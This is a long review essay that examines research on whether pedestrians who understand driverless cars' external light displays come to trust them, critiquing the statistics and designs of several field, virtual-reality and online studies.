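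In the table below, positive numbers in the first two columns are improvements. The last column shows how far the human driver was ahead of the driverless car after the lesson, so a negative number means the driverless car was ahead.

| | Gain from display | Further gain from lesson | Human driver's lead after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.64 | 0.44 (p = 0.037) | −0.24 |
| Easy to predict | 0.54 | 0.60 (p = 0.005) | −0.17 |
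| Less danger | 0.56 | 0.33 (p = 0.021) | −0.13 |
| More relief | 0.54 | 0.46 (p = 0.015) | 0.05 |
| Less hesitation | 0.65 | 0.16 (p = 0.228) | −0.12 |
| Trust | 0.69 | 0.23 (p = 0.132) | 0.18 |

At face value, these results count against the link from mental model to trust. The lesson raised felt understanding and predictability by about half a standard deviation each. It raised trust by half as much, and that increase was not statistically significant. After the lesson, participants rated the driverless car as slightly easier to understand and predict than the human driver, but they still trusted it slightly less.

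One possible explanation is that the lesson taught people what the message meant but not how reliable the car was, so it didn't address any worry that the car might fail to notice them. Liu and Hirayama write that such lessons should cover the car's functional limitations, which theirs did not, and they suggest television commercials to explain, among other things, how far the sensors reach. Participants had also heard before their first crossing that the car could detect pedestrians and would stop before the line, and by the time of the lesson they had seen the driverless car do so ten times.

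### How much the result can bear

Liu and Hirayama found a significant gain in understanding but not in trust, which is weak evidence that the lesson affected the two differently. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores everyone whose score stays the same. Their published test statistics imply that only about nine of the 32 participants changed their score for understanding after the lesson, and only about nine changed their score for trust. Most of the changes in both were improvements. With so few changes, one or two people whose scores fell could have determined whether a result was significant. No gain in trust and a gain as large as the one in understanding are both well within the margin of error.

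The fixed order is a bigger problem. Liu and Hirayama put the human driver first as a baseline, and the car without a display before the car with one so that nobody would think the display had broken. They add that the public will meet these cars in the same order. The lesson had to come last because nobody can unlearn it. But by then participants had made 15 crossings, five of them with the display, and a few more might have raised their scores without any lesson. Practice might also explain some of the gain from the display, which participants saw only after five crossings in front of an empty car without one. A second group that took a break instead of the lesson would have solved most of this problem.

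The lesson's own effect on trust was even smaller than 0.23 if practice helped, but it could have been larger if people were getting tired or bored by the sixteenth crossing. The design can't distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers explained the display to participants, made sure they had followed the explanation, and then asked them whether the car was easy to understand, so saying no would have been slightly awkward. The explanation had less to do with the question about trust, so politeness may account for some of the difference between the two gains. The check before the final crossings did not test accuracy either, because it covered only what participants had just read and seen, and there was no matching check beforehand.

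Both papers also conclude that the lesson brought people's feelings up to the level of the human driver, because the remaining differences were not significant. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equal. By that standard, predictability had already matched the human driver before the lesson (p = 0.059), even though the human driver scored 0.39 higher and the lesson then raised the car's score by 0.60. To show that two conditions are equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range of the true difference falls within that limit. Thirty-two people are too few to do that for differences of this size.

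### Walking speed

Liu and Hirayama also filmed the crossings, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. Technical faults left them with video of 27 people, and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that the main comparisons used only 16.

After the lesson, people walked about 5% more slowly. Their average speed, measured from one second before the car stopped to three seconds after, fell from 295.7 to 280.7 pixels a second (p = 0.025). Liu and Hirayama attribute this to participants being relaxed. They suggest that people hurried for the human driver to avoid being a burden, a concern they link to Japanese culture, and took their time when nobody was waiting. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment by Kooijman and colleagues, a text display made people walk faster. Liu and Hirayama attribute the difference to that display coming on while the car was still approaching,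 when people may still have felt at risk.

The slowing started too early for this to explain all of it. One second before the car stopped, when the display was blank in both conditions, participants were already walking about 6% more slowly than they had before the lesson. Perhaps people who know a message is coming slow down a little to wait for it, or perhaps participants slowed because they had already crossed the same strip of concrete 15 times. Liu and Hirayama rule out fatigue because speeds in the first and last conditions did not differ significantly, but that difference (300.6 against 280.7, p = 0.066) was the largest between any two conditions, and the study had only 16 participants.

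They also expected people with a correct mental model to behave more consistently from one crossing to the next. Around the time the car stopped, speeds varied less after the lesson (standard deviation 105.8, down from 120.8). But between 1.4 and 1.8 seconds after the stop, post-lesson speeds varied more than those in any other condition. Practice could also have caused the drop in variation around the stop.

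### An experiment with an untaught group

A more recent virtual-reality experiment included a comparison group, which the Toyota Stadium experiment lacked. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) tested a cyan strip along the bottom of the windscreen. The strip glowed faintly when the car was not yielding, but when it was, a section brightened and moved towards the side where the pedestrian stood. Fifteen people watched a three-minute video explaining the signals, and another 15 did not. All 30 then encountered cars with and without the strip, some of which yielded while others drove past at 50 kilometres an hour. They pressed a button when they believed the car was yielding, and rated their trust after each encounter.

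With the light, the taught group pressed the button 1.20 seconds sooner than the untaught group, but without it the groups did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the video taught people something specific about the signal and didn't just make them bolder.

In the group taught with a video, the light raised trust by 1.16 points on a 7-point scale from the first encounter. In the untaught group, it made no significant difference until the third encounter, after which that group caught up. The researchers conclude that the video sped up the gain in trust.

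The statistical model's coefficients suggest that most of the light's immediate advantage among taught people came from lower trust in the unlit car. At the first encounter, the taught group trusted the car with the light only about 0.17 points more than the untaught group did, but trusted the car without the light about 0.95 points less.

One explanation is that people who have just learned that a bright patch means yielding take its absence as a bad sign, much as the steady light in Braunschweig seemed to put people off. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, which can easily happen with 15 people in each. If the lesson was the cause, teaching the public one company's signals could reduce trust in other companies, particularly those whose cars have no display.

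The researchers also used a seven-item questionnaire to measure trust in the car in general, rather than in a single encounter. The light raised the questionnaire score by 1.58 points, while the video raised it by 0.09 (p = 0.706). With a standard error of 0.24, the video is unlikely to have raised the score by more than about half a point. But participants first rated these cars on the questionnaire halfway through the experiment, when the untaught group had largely worked out the light. The result therefore shows only that the video had no large lasting effect. The researchers warn that they could detect only fairly large differences between the groups.

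### Asking questions that have right answers

None of these experiments tested pedestrians on how the car works. The button presses come closest, since someone who presses early while a car is yielding has predicted correctly, but the published analysis covers how quickly people pressed, not how often they were wrong.

A field test in Germany came somewhat closer to testing this. *Pedestrians' Mental Model Development after Initial Encounters with Automated Driving Systems* (2022) reports on 37 people who learned about an automated car and then encountered it 60 times over three days. Some saw a display of only the car's status, while others also saw whether it had perceived them and whether it would yield. The researchers measured mental models with a questionnaire about what the car could do. Those who saw the fuller display rated the car higher on communicating whether it would yield.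 Everyone received instruction, so the experiment cannot show what it contributed, but the researchers still warn designers about misconceptions in pedestrians' mental models.

Research on drivers is further along, and it shows why self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In one experiment in the thesis *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people watched an AI coach teach them to drive on a racetrack. Afterwards, 93% agreed that it had helped them understand this kind of driving better. They also rated their own expertise higher than before and trusted autonomous vehicles more in general. But scores on a five-question quiz about the best line around the track did not differ significantly between groups that had received different versions of the coaching. The researchers gave the quiz only at the end, so it is unclear whether the participants had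 learned much.

Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, used a neater method. Their simulated car had two systems. One needed the driver to keep supervising, while the other drove itself but worked only under certain conditions. Drivers rated the same statements about both systems. One example, that the system could not be switched on above a certain speed, was true of the self-driving system and false of the supervised one, so a driver who agreed with it both times would be wrong about one of the systems.

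Among drivers who had received only basic information, average agreement with the speed statement was 4.00 out of 7 for the self-driving system and 5.00 for the supervised one, although the self-driving system should have scored higher. Among those who had read an owner's manual, the averages were 6.27 for the self-driving system and 2.61 for the supervised one. An interactive tutorial produced nearly the same scores. The margins of error were wide, but the instruction clearly moved people's beliefs in the right direction for both systems, which friendly contact with a researcher would not have done. The researchers then measured how well people operated the car, but not how much they trusted it.

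Other driver studies also found that teaching works in this sense. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) trained people to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Training raised their scores on knowledge tests, and in a simulated drive the trained groups were better than a control group at telling what the system was doing. Text-based training improved knowledge the most. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant compared no training, an owner's manual and an online course. In the paper's full title, they credit the online course with "glaringly better mental models and behaviour".

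Whether trust follows is much less clear. For a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) surveyed drivers who had used driver-assistance systems and found that knowing more about the systems' limitations had no significant effect on their trust in the systems or their intention to rely on them. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* reports that drivers gained adequate mental models and more trust whether they were instructed before or during the drive. Every group received instruction, so the drive itself could have produced the trust. In the online experiment *Driver Instruction for Automated Vehicles* (2022), instruction designed to make learners feel competent led to higher trust at a later follow-up than the other versions did, but it did not significantly affect acceptance.

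Drivers are an imperfect guide to pedestrians because they chose the car, can usually take over, and are often taught about it to keep them from trusting it too much. But pedestrians can trust the car too much as well, which complicates research on them. An accurate lesson should raise the trust of people who underrate the car and lower the trust of people who overrate it. If half the participants start out too trusting and half too suspicious, a perfect lesson could change everyone's trust and leave the average the same. At Toyota Stadium the car stopped and waited every time, so more trust was appropriate for nearly everyone, but it might not be on a public road.

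A proper test would therefore compare each person's beliefs, before and after the lesson, with what the car actually does. After the Toyota Stadium lesson, for example, researchers could ask whether a car that has stopped but shown no message has detected you. Someone who had learned that the message follows detection should say that she can't count on it. Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, similarly asked whether pedestrians could tell a car that was yielding to them from one that was slowing for traffic further ahead. Researchers could also ask people how confident they are in each answer, to measure both felt and accurate understanding.

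An experiment with a randomly assigned comparison group would need far more participants than any of these pedestrian experiments had. If the true effect on trust is the 0.23 standard deviations that Liu and Hirayama observed, each of the two groups would need about 300 people to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting it.

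## How understanding and trust change over repeated encounters

When a company starts running driverless cars in a city, most pedestrians get no instruction and form their beliefs from what they see on the street. If understanding leads to trust, a pedestrian's trust should grow as she repeatedly sees the cars stop. Several research groups have tested this by bringing the same people back for further sessions or by keeping them at one crossing long enough for their opinions to change.

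### Three days of virtual crossings

Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, had 24 people in Germany cross a virtual street on three days within a week. Each day they crossed four times, with and without a display on the cars, and in traffic that was either all driverless or mixed with ordinary cars. The display was a cyan light bar on the bumper that pulsed when the car was going to yield. Cars approached at 50 kilometres an hour and braked for anyone who stood at the kerb. The paper does not mention teaching participants what the light meant.

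After each crossing, participants rated four statements about their understanding, such as "I was able to understand why things happened", and two about their trust, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 13 people from Germany and 15 from the United States, who crossed the same street with a keyboard and mouse. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

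| | Virtual reality (24 people) | Online (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, without and with the light | 3.69 and 4.16 | 2.73 and 2.99 |
| Trust, without and with the light | 3.98 and 4.27 | 3.35 and 3.68 |
| Understanding, first and third day | 3.74 and 4.11 | no significant change |
| Trust, first and third day | no significant change | no significant change |

In virtual reality, three days of practice raised understanding by 0.37 points, nearly as much as the light did. Participants also felt safer by the third day (2.38 against 1.77 on a scale from −3 to 3) and found crossing less mentally demanding. Colley and colleagues write in their abstract that repeated encounters also raised trust, but in their laboratory results only the light affected trust.

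The Toyota Stadium lesson produced much the same pattern, with a clear gain in understanding and a small, uncertain one in trust. Trust may have had little room to grow, since it averaged 4.16 out of 5 over the whole experiment. With 24 people, the study also had a good chance of detecting only fairly large changes, about 0.6 standard deviations or more. An earlier virtual-reality study by Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), with 18 people on a single day, found that trust rose with repetition, according to the 2024 paper. So these results don't show that experience has no effect on trust.

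The online ratings are weak evidence that trust may not need understanding. Even with the light, participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the cars made sense to them (2.99, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale), but they trusted the cars somewhat (3.68). The evidence is weak because people may use the two sets of questions differently.

Practice also changed how people used the light. In virtual reality, the same participants waited longer on the pavement as the days went by in trials where the cars had the light, and less in trials where they didn't. A crossing took 20.3 seconds on average with the light and 18.5 without. Colley and colleagues think that participants came to rely on the light and waited for it. Some participants said they had stopped paying attention to it by the end, but their ratings of how much it influenced their decisions went up over the three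 days. If the ratings are accurate, participants were learning to wait for the light even though they could have crossed without it.

### Collisions

Collisions are better evidence than ratings for judging whether someone's understanding is accurate, because a collision means the participant misjudged what the car would do. The virtual cars braked hard for people who stepped out rashly, and the researchers counted a collision when a car still hit the participant.

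In virtual reality, people collided slightly less often with cars that had the light (0.10 collisions per crossing, against 0.13 without it). That is about 14 collisions against 19, in 144 crossings each. Colley and colleagues report an F statistic of 71, which is far too large for a gap of five collisions. Their rank-based test probably works poorly on data that are mostly zeros. On the third day, in mixed traffic, people collided more often with the cars that had the light.

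In the online study, the light was associated with more collisions in both countries. The American participants' collisions increased over the three days, even though participants reported less mental effort with repetition. Colley and colleagues suggest that Americans stepped out earlier. That may be true, but being hit in a browser game has no real consequences, the researchers paid a flat $15 for completing the study, and three of the Americans took unusually long routes across the road, which gave cars more time to hit them. The safest conclusion is that practice did not reliably make people better at avoiding the cars.

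### Practice with the car and practice with the task

People who repeat an experiment learn about both the car and how the experiment works. A study in Darmstadt, Germany, shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of learning.

Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, recruited 21 people in their twenties for three sessions over five days. The supposedly driverless car had a hidden driver, and the researchers excluded three participants who discovered this and one who did not finish. The car approached at 20 kilometres an hour, and either drove past or began braking 22 metres away and stopped about a metre short. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. In each session, they received an explanation of the display, then encountered an ordinary car with a visible driver four times,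 and then the supposedly driverless car 20 times.

The table gives the average share of the car's approach, from 40 metres to 2 metres away, during which participants held the button down.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car that yields | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Ordinary car that yields | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Driverless car that drives past | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| Ordinary car that drives past | 46% | 47% | 48% |

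People felt safer with experience only when the car was yielding. If practice had merely made them bolder, they should also have held the button for longer in front of cars that drove past, but they did not. Their sense of safety continued to match what the car was doing, which is consistent with their learning something true about it.

But the gain was largest, and statistically significant, for the ordinary car, which participants had dealt with all their lives. The driverless car's gain of six points was not significant (p = 0.087). The ordinary car came first in every session, so its low score of 70% probably reflects people getting used to the button. Joisten and colleagues conclude that experience makes people feel safer close to a yielding driverless car, especially if its display shows that it has detected them and will yield. They base this on graphs of the last ten metres, where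 participants who had seen that display felt safe in every trial of the third session, but the differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) report a similar result in *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent*, in which participants watched videos of approaching cars over three sessions. According to Joisten and colleagues, participants decided faster, felt more confident about crossing and felt safer as they gained experience. Confidence and perceived safety are again feelings, and a person can decide faster either because she has understood the car or because she has stopped thinking about it.

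Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, criticised that study for measuring learning with ratings and measured decisions instead. Twenty students in Israel looked at still pictures of a car with a sign on its roof and pressed a key to say whether it was safe to cross. The car was 9 or 20 metres away. The sign was green or red, used words or a symbol, and gave either the car's state ("Slowing") or advice ("Cross"). Participants went through 108 pictures in three blocks with 30-second breaks, and the session took about half an hour.

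The students went against the sign in 25% of their decisions. As the experiment went on, they did so less often, decided faster, and looked at the sign fewer times. The improvement was about the same for every kind of sign.

Hochman and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with the car's sign. The 20 pictures with the highest error rates all had a green sign, meaning that people could cross, and 18 of them showed the car only 9 metres away. The typical "error" was therefore refusing to step out in front of a nearby car with a green sign. When the sign was red and the car was close, students chose to cross anyway in 14 of 466 decisions, and one person made eight of those.

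The students saw only still pictures, which couldn't show whether the car stopped. They became more likely to obey the sign, but had no way to learn whether it was reliable. Their increased obedience could be useful if the signs are always right, but it falls short of an accurate mental model. A student who kept refusing to walk out 9 metres in front of a car arguably made the more sensible choice.

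### Twenty minutes among working robotaxis

The most realistic experiment took place in Guangzhou, in southern China, where robotaxis already carry paying passengers. For *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) recruited 33 people who lived near a zebra crossing with no traffic light, inside a zone where the robotaxis operate. The participants crossed the 15-metre road as many times as they could in 20 minutes, among buses, lorries, ordinary cars and robotaxis. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, also sent one of its cars back and forth through the crossing. A roof light on each robotaxi showed that it was driving itself.

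Chang and colleagues told participants that the Pony.ai car drove itself but did not teach them how it would behave. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after, and the researchers report that trust rose.

How much it rose is hard to work out. The researchers fitted a model that, with its less important parts left out, looks like this:

trust = a + b × after + c × I + d × (after × I) + e × errors + …

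Here "after" is 0 for the first questionnaire and 1 for the second. I is a score from 1 to 7 for how comfortable a person is dealing with driverless cars as a pedestrian, taken from a questionnaire about pedestrians' receptivity to the cars. "Errors" is how often a person reports making mistakes as a pedestrian, such as crossing without checking the traffic.

People with a higher comfort score (I) gained more trust over the crossings. Each extra point of I was associated with 0.69 more trust before the crossings and 0.82 more afterwards. The difference of about 0.13, which is the coefficient d, was significant (p = 0.01). The coefficient b was not significant (p = 0.2), but this doesn't count against the claim that trust rose, because b is the change for someone whose I is zero and the scale for I starts at 1.

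The paper's table lists d as −0.31 with a standard error of 0.34, which fits neither the two slopes nor the p-value and may be a misprint. Chang and colleagues also don't report average trust scores before and after, so their claim that trust rose is plausible, but readers can't tell by how much.

Another problem with I is that participants answered those questions after the crossings, in the same sitting as the second trust questionnaire. Somebody who had just had a pleasant 20 minutes would probably score high on both, so the result can't show that people who were more open to the cars beforehand learned to trust them faster.

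The experiment also had no control group. People may trust the cars more after 20 minutes because they have watched them stop, because they have crossed a busy road dozens of times and feel relaxed, or because a researcher who has introduced them to a robotaxi is asking the same questions again. A second group that crossed the same road when no robotaxis were running, or one that only stood and watched, would have helped distinguish these explanations. The Pony.ai car also carried a safety driver in the front seat, who never intervened but may have reassured pedestrians.

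Chang and colleagues also found that people who make more mistakes as pedestrians trusted the cars more, as did those who are less inclined to give way politely. They suggest this is because the cars always responded safely to such people's mistakes. Someone who steps out without looking and sees the robotaxi brake has more reason to think robotaxis are reliable than someone who waits for the car to pass.

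The data don't really support the idea that experience with forgiving cars produces overtrust. If the cars' forgiveness built up trust during the experiment, careless people's trust should have grown more than careful people's. The researchers tested for this difference, but it dropped out of their final model. Careless people trusted the cars more on both questionnaires, including the one they filled in before the first crossing. Perhaps people who are relaxed about traffic are also relaxed about driverless cars. However, participants lived near a robotaxi zone, so some could have had their mistakes forgiven in the months before the experiment.

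No robotaxi failed to stop during those 20 minutes, so it was reasonable for participants to trust them more. It is less clear how far that trust should extend, because personal experience builds confidence much faster than it provides evidence. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has never gone wrong in n attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Someone who has stepped out in front of a car 30 times and seen it stop every time can be fairly sure only that it fails less than one time in ten.

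### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always yield would take priority whenever they liked. He based this on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

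Pedestrians today mostly let cars go first, even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because they would be hurt much more badly in a collision and can't rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. A driverless car doesn't get drunk, and its makers have programmed it to obey the law. As long as it has enough room to brake, a pedestrian can step out and be confident that it will stop.

A pedestrian should step out if p × C < T, where p is the probability that the car won't stop, C is how bad a collision would be, and T is the value of the time she saves. Suppose she would save ten seconds and considers a collision as bad as losing ten million seconds, or about four months. Then she should step out only if p is below one in a million. So the argument works only if pedestrians believe that the cars almost never fail to stop, which is much stronger than believing that they usually stop. Pedestrians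 can't learn this from their own encounters. They would have to rely on the cars' general reputation, or else step out a little way and see what happens, which is much less risky.

Millard-Ball expects this to slow car travel in dense city centres and shift some trips to walking and cycling. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake. Planners could respond by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by giving the streets over to pedestrians.

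This complicates the claim that understanding leads to acceptance, because the same true belief could affect two groups in opposite ways. Pedestrians who know they can always go first might welcome the cars, but passengers whose cars keep stopping for pedestrians might not. A UC Santa Cruz summary of Millard-Ball's paper notes that this disadvantage could slow the cars' adoption. Millard-Ball seems fairly comfortable with that prospect. According to *Dear Reader*, a 2021 editorial, he likes driverless cars to the extent that they push cities towards being good places to walk and cycle.

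The argument that pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars assumes they can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports the view that in mixed traffic they often won't be able to, and may wait to be safe. Pedestrians can recognize a robotaxi by its sensors, and a turquoise lamp would let them recognize an ordinary-looking Mercedes that is driving itself. So a lamp that companies fit to reassure pedestrians could also show them which cars they can safely step in front of.

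### Do pedestrians take advantage?

Some laboratory results are consistent with Millard-Ball's view. In Jayaraman and colleagues' virtual street experiment, where every car stopped, people who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them and spent more time jaywalking, though they faced no real danger.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real vehicle, a small self-driving pod that moves at 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. They programmed it to yield only some of the time, by choosing at random at each moment between going fast and going slow. The chance that it had given way grew as it got closer to the pedestrian but never reached 100%, so a pedestrian who pushed in front always took some risk, in this setting mostly of an uncomfortably close pass. Soni and Fox hope this risk will keep cars from getting stuck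 behind a continuous stream of people.

Their 27 participants each made 20 crossings. They stepped on tiles to slow them down, and knew the vehicle might try to go first. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. This number means little, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the vehicle won, which pushes the result towards an even split.

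The three emergency stops are more informative. By law, an operator had to sit in the vehicle holding a stop switch, and had to use it three times. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the switch. They were relying on the one part of the system they were sure would protect them. This is the behavior Millard-Ball predicts, though on a very small scale and with a vehicle that could hardly hurt anyone.

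Soni and Fox also estimated, from how early participants gave way, that they considered a collision as bad as a three-second delay. For a real car, one would expect the equivalent of millions of seconds. How people play chicken with a vehicle this slow is therefore weak evidence of what they would do on a main road.

Evidence from real streets is thin and mixed. The clearest cases of exploitation involve people who have something to gain from stopping a car. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported on a viral video of two men who stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car did not move. They presumably would not have tried this with a taxi driver, who could have reversed or shouted at them.

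Drivers also seem to take advantage of driverless cars' caution. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers in China described their robotaxis as overcautious, and one said that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". A passenger in Wuhan complained of hard braking whenever other cars changed lanes. These are passengers' impressions, and the passengers had no count of how often drivers cut in front of ordinary taxis.

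Pedestrians seem more timid around driverless cars than around human drivers. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025), an analysis of recorded city traffic, found 23 cases in which a pedestrian hesitated in front of a car turning left. Nine involved driverless cars, although these made up only a small part of the traffic. Several pedestrians started slowing down as the car entered the intersection and kept slowing even though the car did nothing sudden. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which probably showed pedestrians that it was safe to carry on. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the hesitation suggests that these pedestrians weren't sure the car would yield.

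Pedestrians may be right to hesitate, because the cars don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, repeatedly stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past him. According to Slashdot's summary, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo responded that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars alongside don't.

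Fowler took one step and waited, so the software may have predicted that he would not cross. If so, the car is more likely to stop for a pedestrian who strides out than for one who checks first. People could learn from this that boldness works, even though the cars do not always yield.

Waymo has also been changing how its cars drive. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo that crept forward before a person had finished crossing, and reports that the company wants its cars to be more assertive so that they fit in with traffic and are easier to predict. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the cars were driving impatiently around pedestrians and had started bending traffic laws.

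This is a sensible response to the problem that Millard-Ball described, but it also makes past experience a less reliable guide to how the cars will behave. None of the experiments over several sessions changed how the car drove between sessions, whereas a company can change a whole fleet overnight with a software update. Someone who has learned over two years that these cars always wait could have an inaccurate mental model after an update, with no way of knowing until a car fails to wait.

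## When a pedestrian trusts a signal that is wrong

Researchers can't safely have a real car signal that it will stop and then drive on, but they can do this in a simulator or on a screen. They can then see whether people who have learned to trust a display also know that it can be wrong. A pedestrian with an accurate mental model would know this and keep watching the car.

### A false signal after 18 true ones

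In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested 60 students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, at the University of Leeds. Participants could walk freely in a virtual street projected around them and see their own bodies. A driverless car came round a blind corner at 48 kilometres an hour, and the participant decided whether to cross a single lane in front of it. After each of 50 crossings, participants rated from 1 to 10 how risky the crossing had felt, how well they understood the car and how much they trusted it.

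A thick white band of light ran around the top of the car and its grille, and pulsed to signal that the car would yield. Participants had read on the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that an unlit car might or might not yield. In every block of 12 crossings, six cars lit up and stopped, two stopped without lighting up, and four drove past unlit. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half one second after. The researchers expected the early light to make people less careful, because people could set off before the car had slowed.

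After three blocks, everyone had seen 18 true signals, plus one in practice. They trusted the car more when it lit up, felt they understood it better and stepped out sooner. On the next crossing, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed and reached the crossing 2.8 seconds later. Walking across the lane takes about three seconds, so anyone who set off the moment the light came on was still in the lane when the car arrived.

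Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road as the car passed. Some were already backing out, but others were more than a metre into the lane, so the car hit them. Over the first three blocks, the same people had 636 encounters with unlit cars that drove past, and were on the road in only four of them. The unlit cars moved exactly as the lit car did, so the light caused the difference.

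The researchers left out seven people who had often walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping, because they considered this behavior unrealistic. Depending on what those seven did at the false signal, the share among all 60 was between 32% and 43%. The rate on a real street could well be lower, because a virtual car can't hurt anyone and pedestrians who haven't had the light explained may not notice it.

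After the false signal, participants' average trust was about 2 out of 10 and their perceived risk about 8. But they gave these ratings after the car had passed. Three seconds earlier, 19 of them had felt enough trust to step onto the road.

Everyone then made another 12 crossings in which the light was always right, followed by a second false signal. The table shows how many people were on the road when the car passed.

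| | Early light (28 people) | Late light (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 | 5 (20%) |

Trust recovered almost at once in the block between the two false signals, but not completely. Compared with before the first false signal, the early-light group trusted the car less, felt more at risk and stepped out later. The late-light group also stepped out later, but their ratings of risk and understanding did not change significantly, and their drop in trust was of borderline significance (p = 0.057).

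The difference at the second false signal was statistically significant and the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that people with the early light had learned to wait a moment and check that the car was slowing, because they could do so and still set off early, while the late light left too little time for this. The car's distance may also have played a part. The false light came on when the car was 38 metres away for everyone. Going by the speeds and braking rates in the paper, true signals had come on at about 46 or 56 metres for the early group and about 21 or 31 metres for the late group. The late group had not seen a lit car as far away as 38 metres since the practice session, so it may have looked especially safe to them.

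The early-light group is the clearest case in this literature of people trusting a car less as their beliefs about it became more accurate. Until the first false signal, they trusted the lit car and wrongly believed that a lit car always stops. The false signal corrected that belief. They then trusted the car less, and none of them was on the road the second time.

### What 18 true signals are worth

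The 19 people's trust in the light matched the evidence they had. The light had been right every time they had seen it, and the researchers had told them what it meant. But that evidence was not enough for the decision they were making.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple way to turn a run of successes into a forecast. If something has worked s times out of n, and you knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the probability that it works next time is

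(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With 18 true signals out of 18, this gives 19/20, or 95%. A light that is right 95% of the time is far too unreliable to justify stepping in front of a car, though most people would call it reliable. The pedestrian in Millard-Ball's game of chicken would save ten seconds by stepping out and considers a collision as bad as losing ten million seconds. For her, a 5% risk of being hit is an expected loss of 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, in exchange for saving ten seconds.

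Under the rule of succession, the pedestrian would have to see about a million correct signals in a row to reach her threshold of one failure in a million. At ten signals a day, that would take about 270 years.

A light that is wrong once in a thousand times has a 98% chance of being right 18 times in a row, so a pedestrian who has seen it 18 times usually can't tell it from a perfect one.

The rule assumes that a pedestrian starts out knowing nothing, but a real one may reasonably suppose that a car company has tested its lights.

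Even so, a pedestrian would benefit most from knowing when a signal is likely to mislead her, and she can't learn that from true signals, however many she sees. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that on a real street the equivalent of their false signal may not be a fault, since a car may light up because it is going to stop for somebody further down the road.

The pedestrian can also wait a second to see whether the car is slowing, which gives her evidence besides the signal.

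### Following the light or following the car

Researchers disagree about how many people look. For *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), Lau, Jipp and Oehl showed 149 people online videos of a small driverless car and a driverless bus approaching at 30 kilometres an hour through a shared space. As with the van in Braunschweig, a light band under the windscreen was off, steady or pulsing, and the researchers had explained beforehand that a pulse meant the vehicle would yield. The pulsing began when the vehicle was 25 metres away, but in some videos the vehicle did not slow down. Each video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, and participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7.

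| | No light | Pulsing light | Gain from the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that yields | 3.96 | 5.75 | 1.79 |
| Car that drives on | 1.89 | 3.55 | 1.66 |
| Bus that yields | 3.78 | 5.67 | 1.89 |
| Bus that drives on | 1.66 | 3.54 | 1.88 |

The light raised people's willingness to cross by about the same amount whether its signal was true or false. If they had checked the light against the vehicle's movement, the false signal should have had a much smaller effect. They judged the bus more threatening and more dangerous than the car, but they were no more sceptical of its light.

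Participants also rated how much the light had helped them decide. When the car's signal was false, people who felt more helped by it were also more willing to cross (r = 0.81). Their feeling of understanding was least useful here because it rested on false information.

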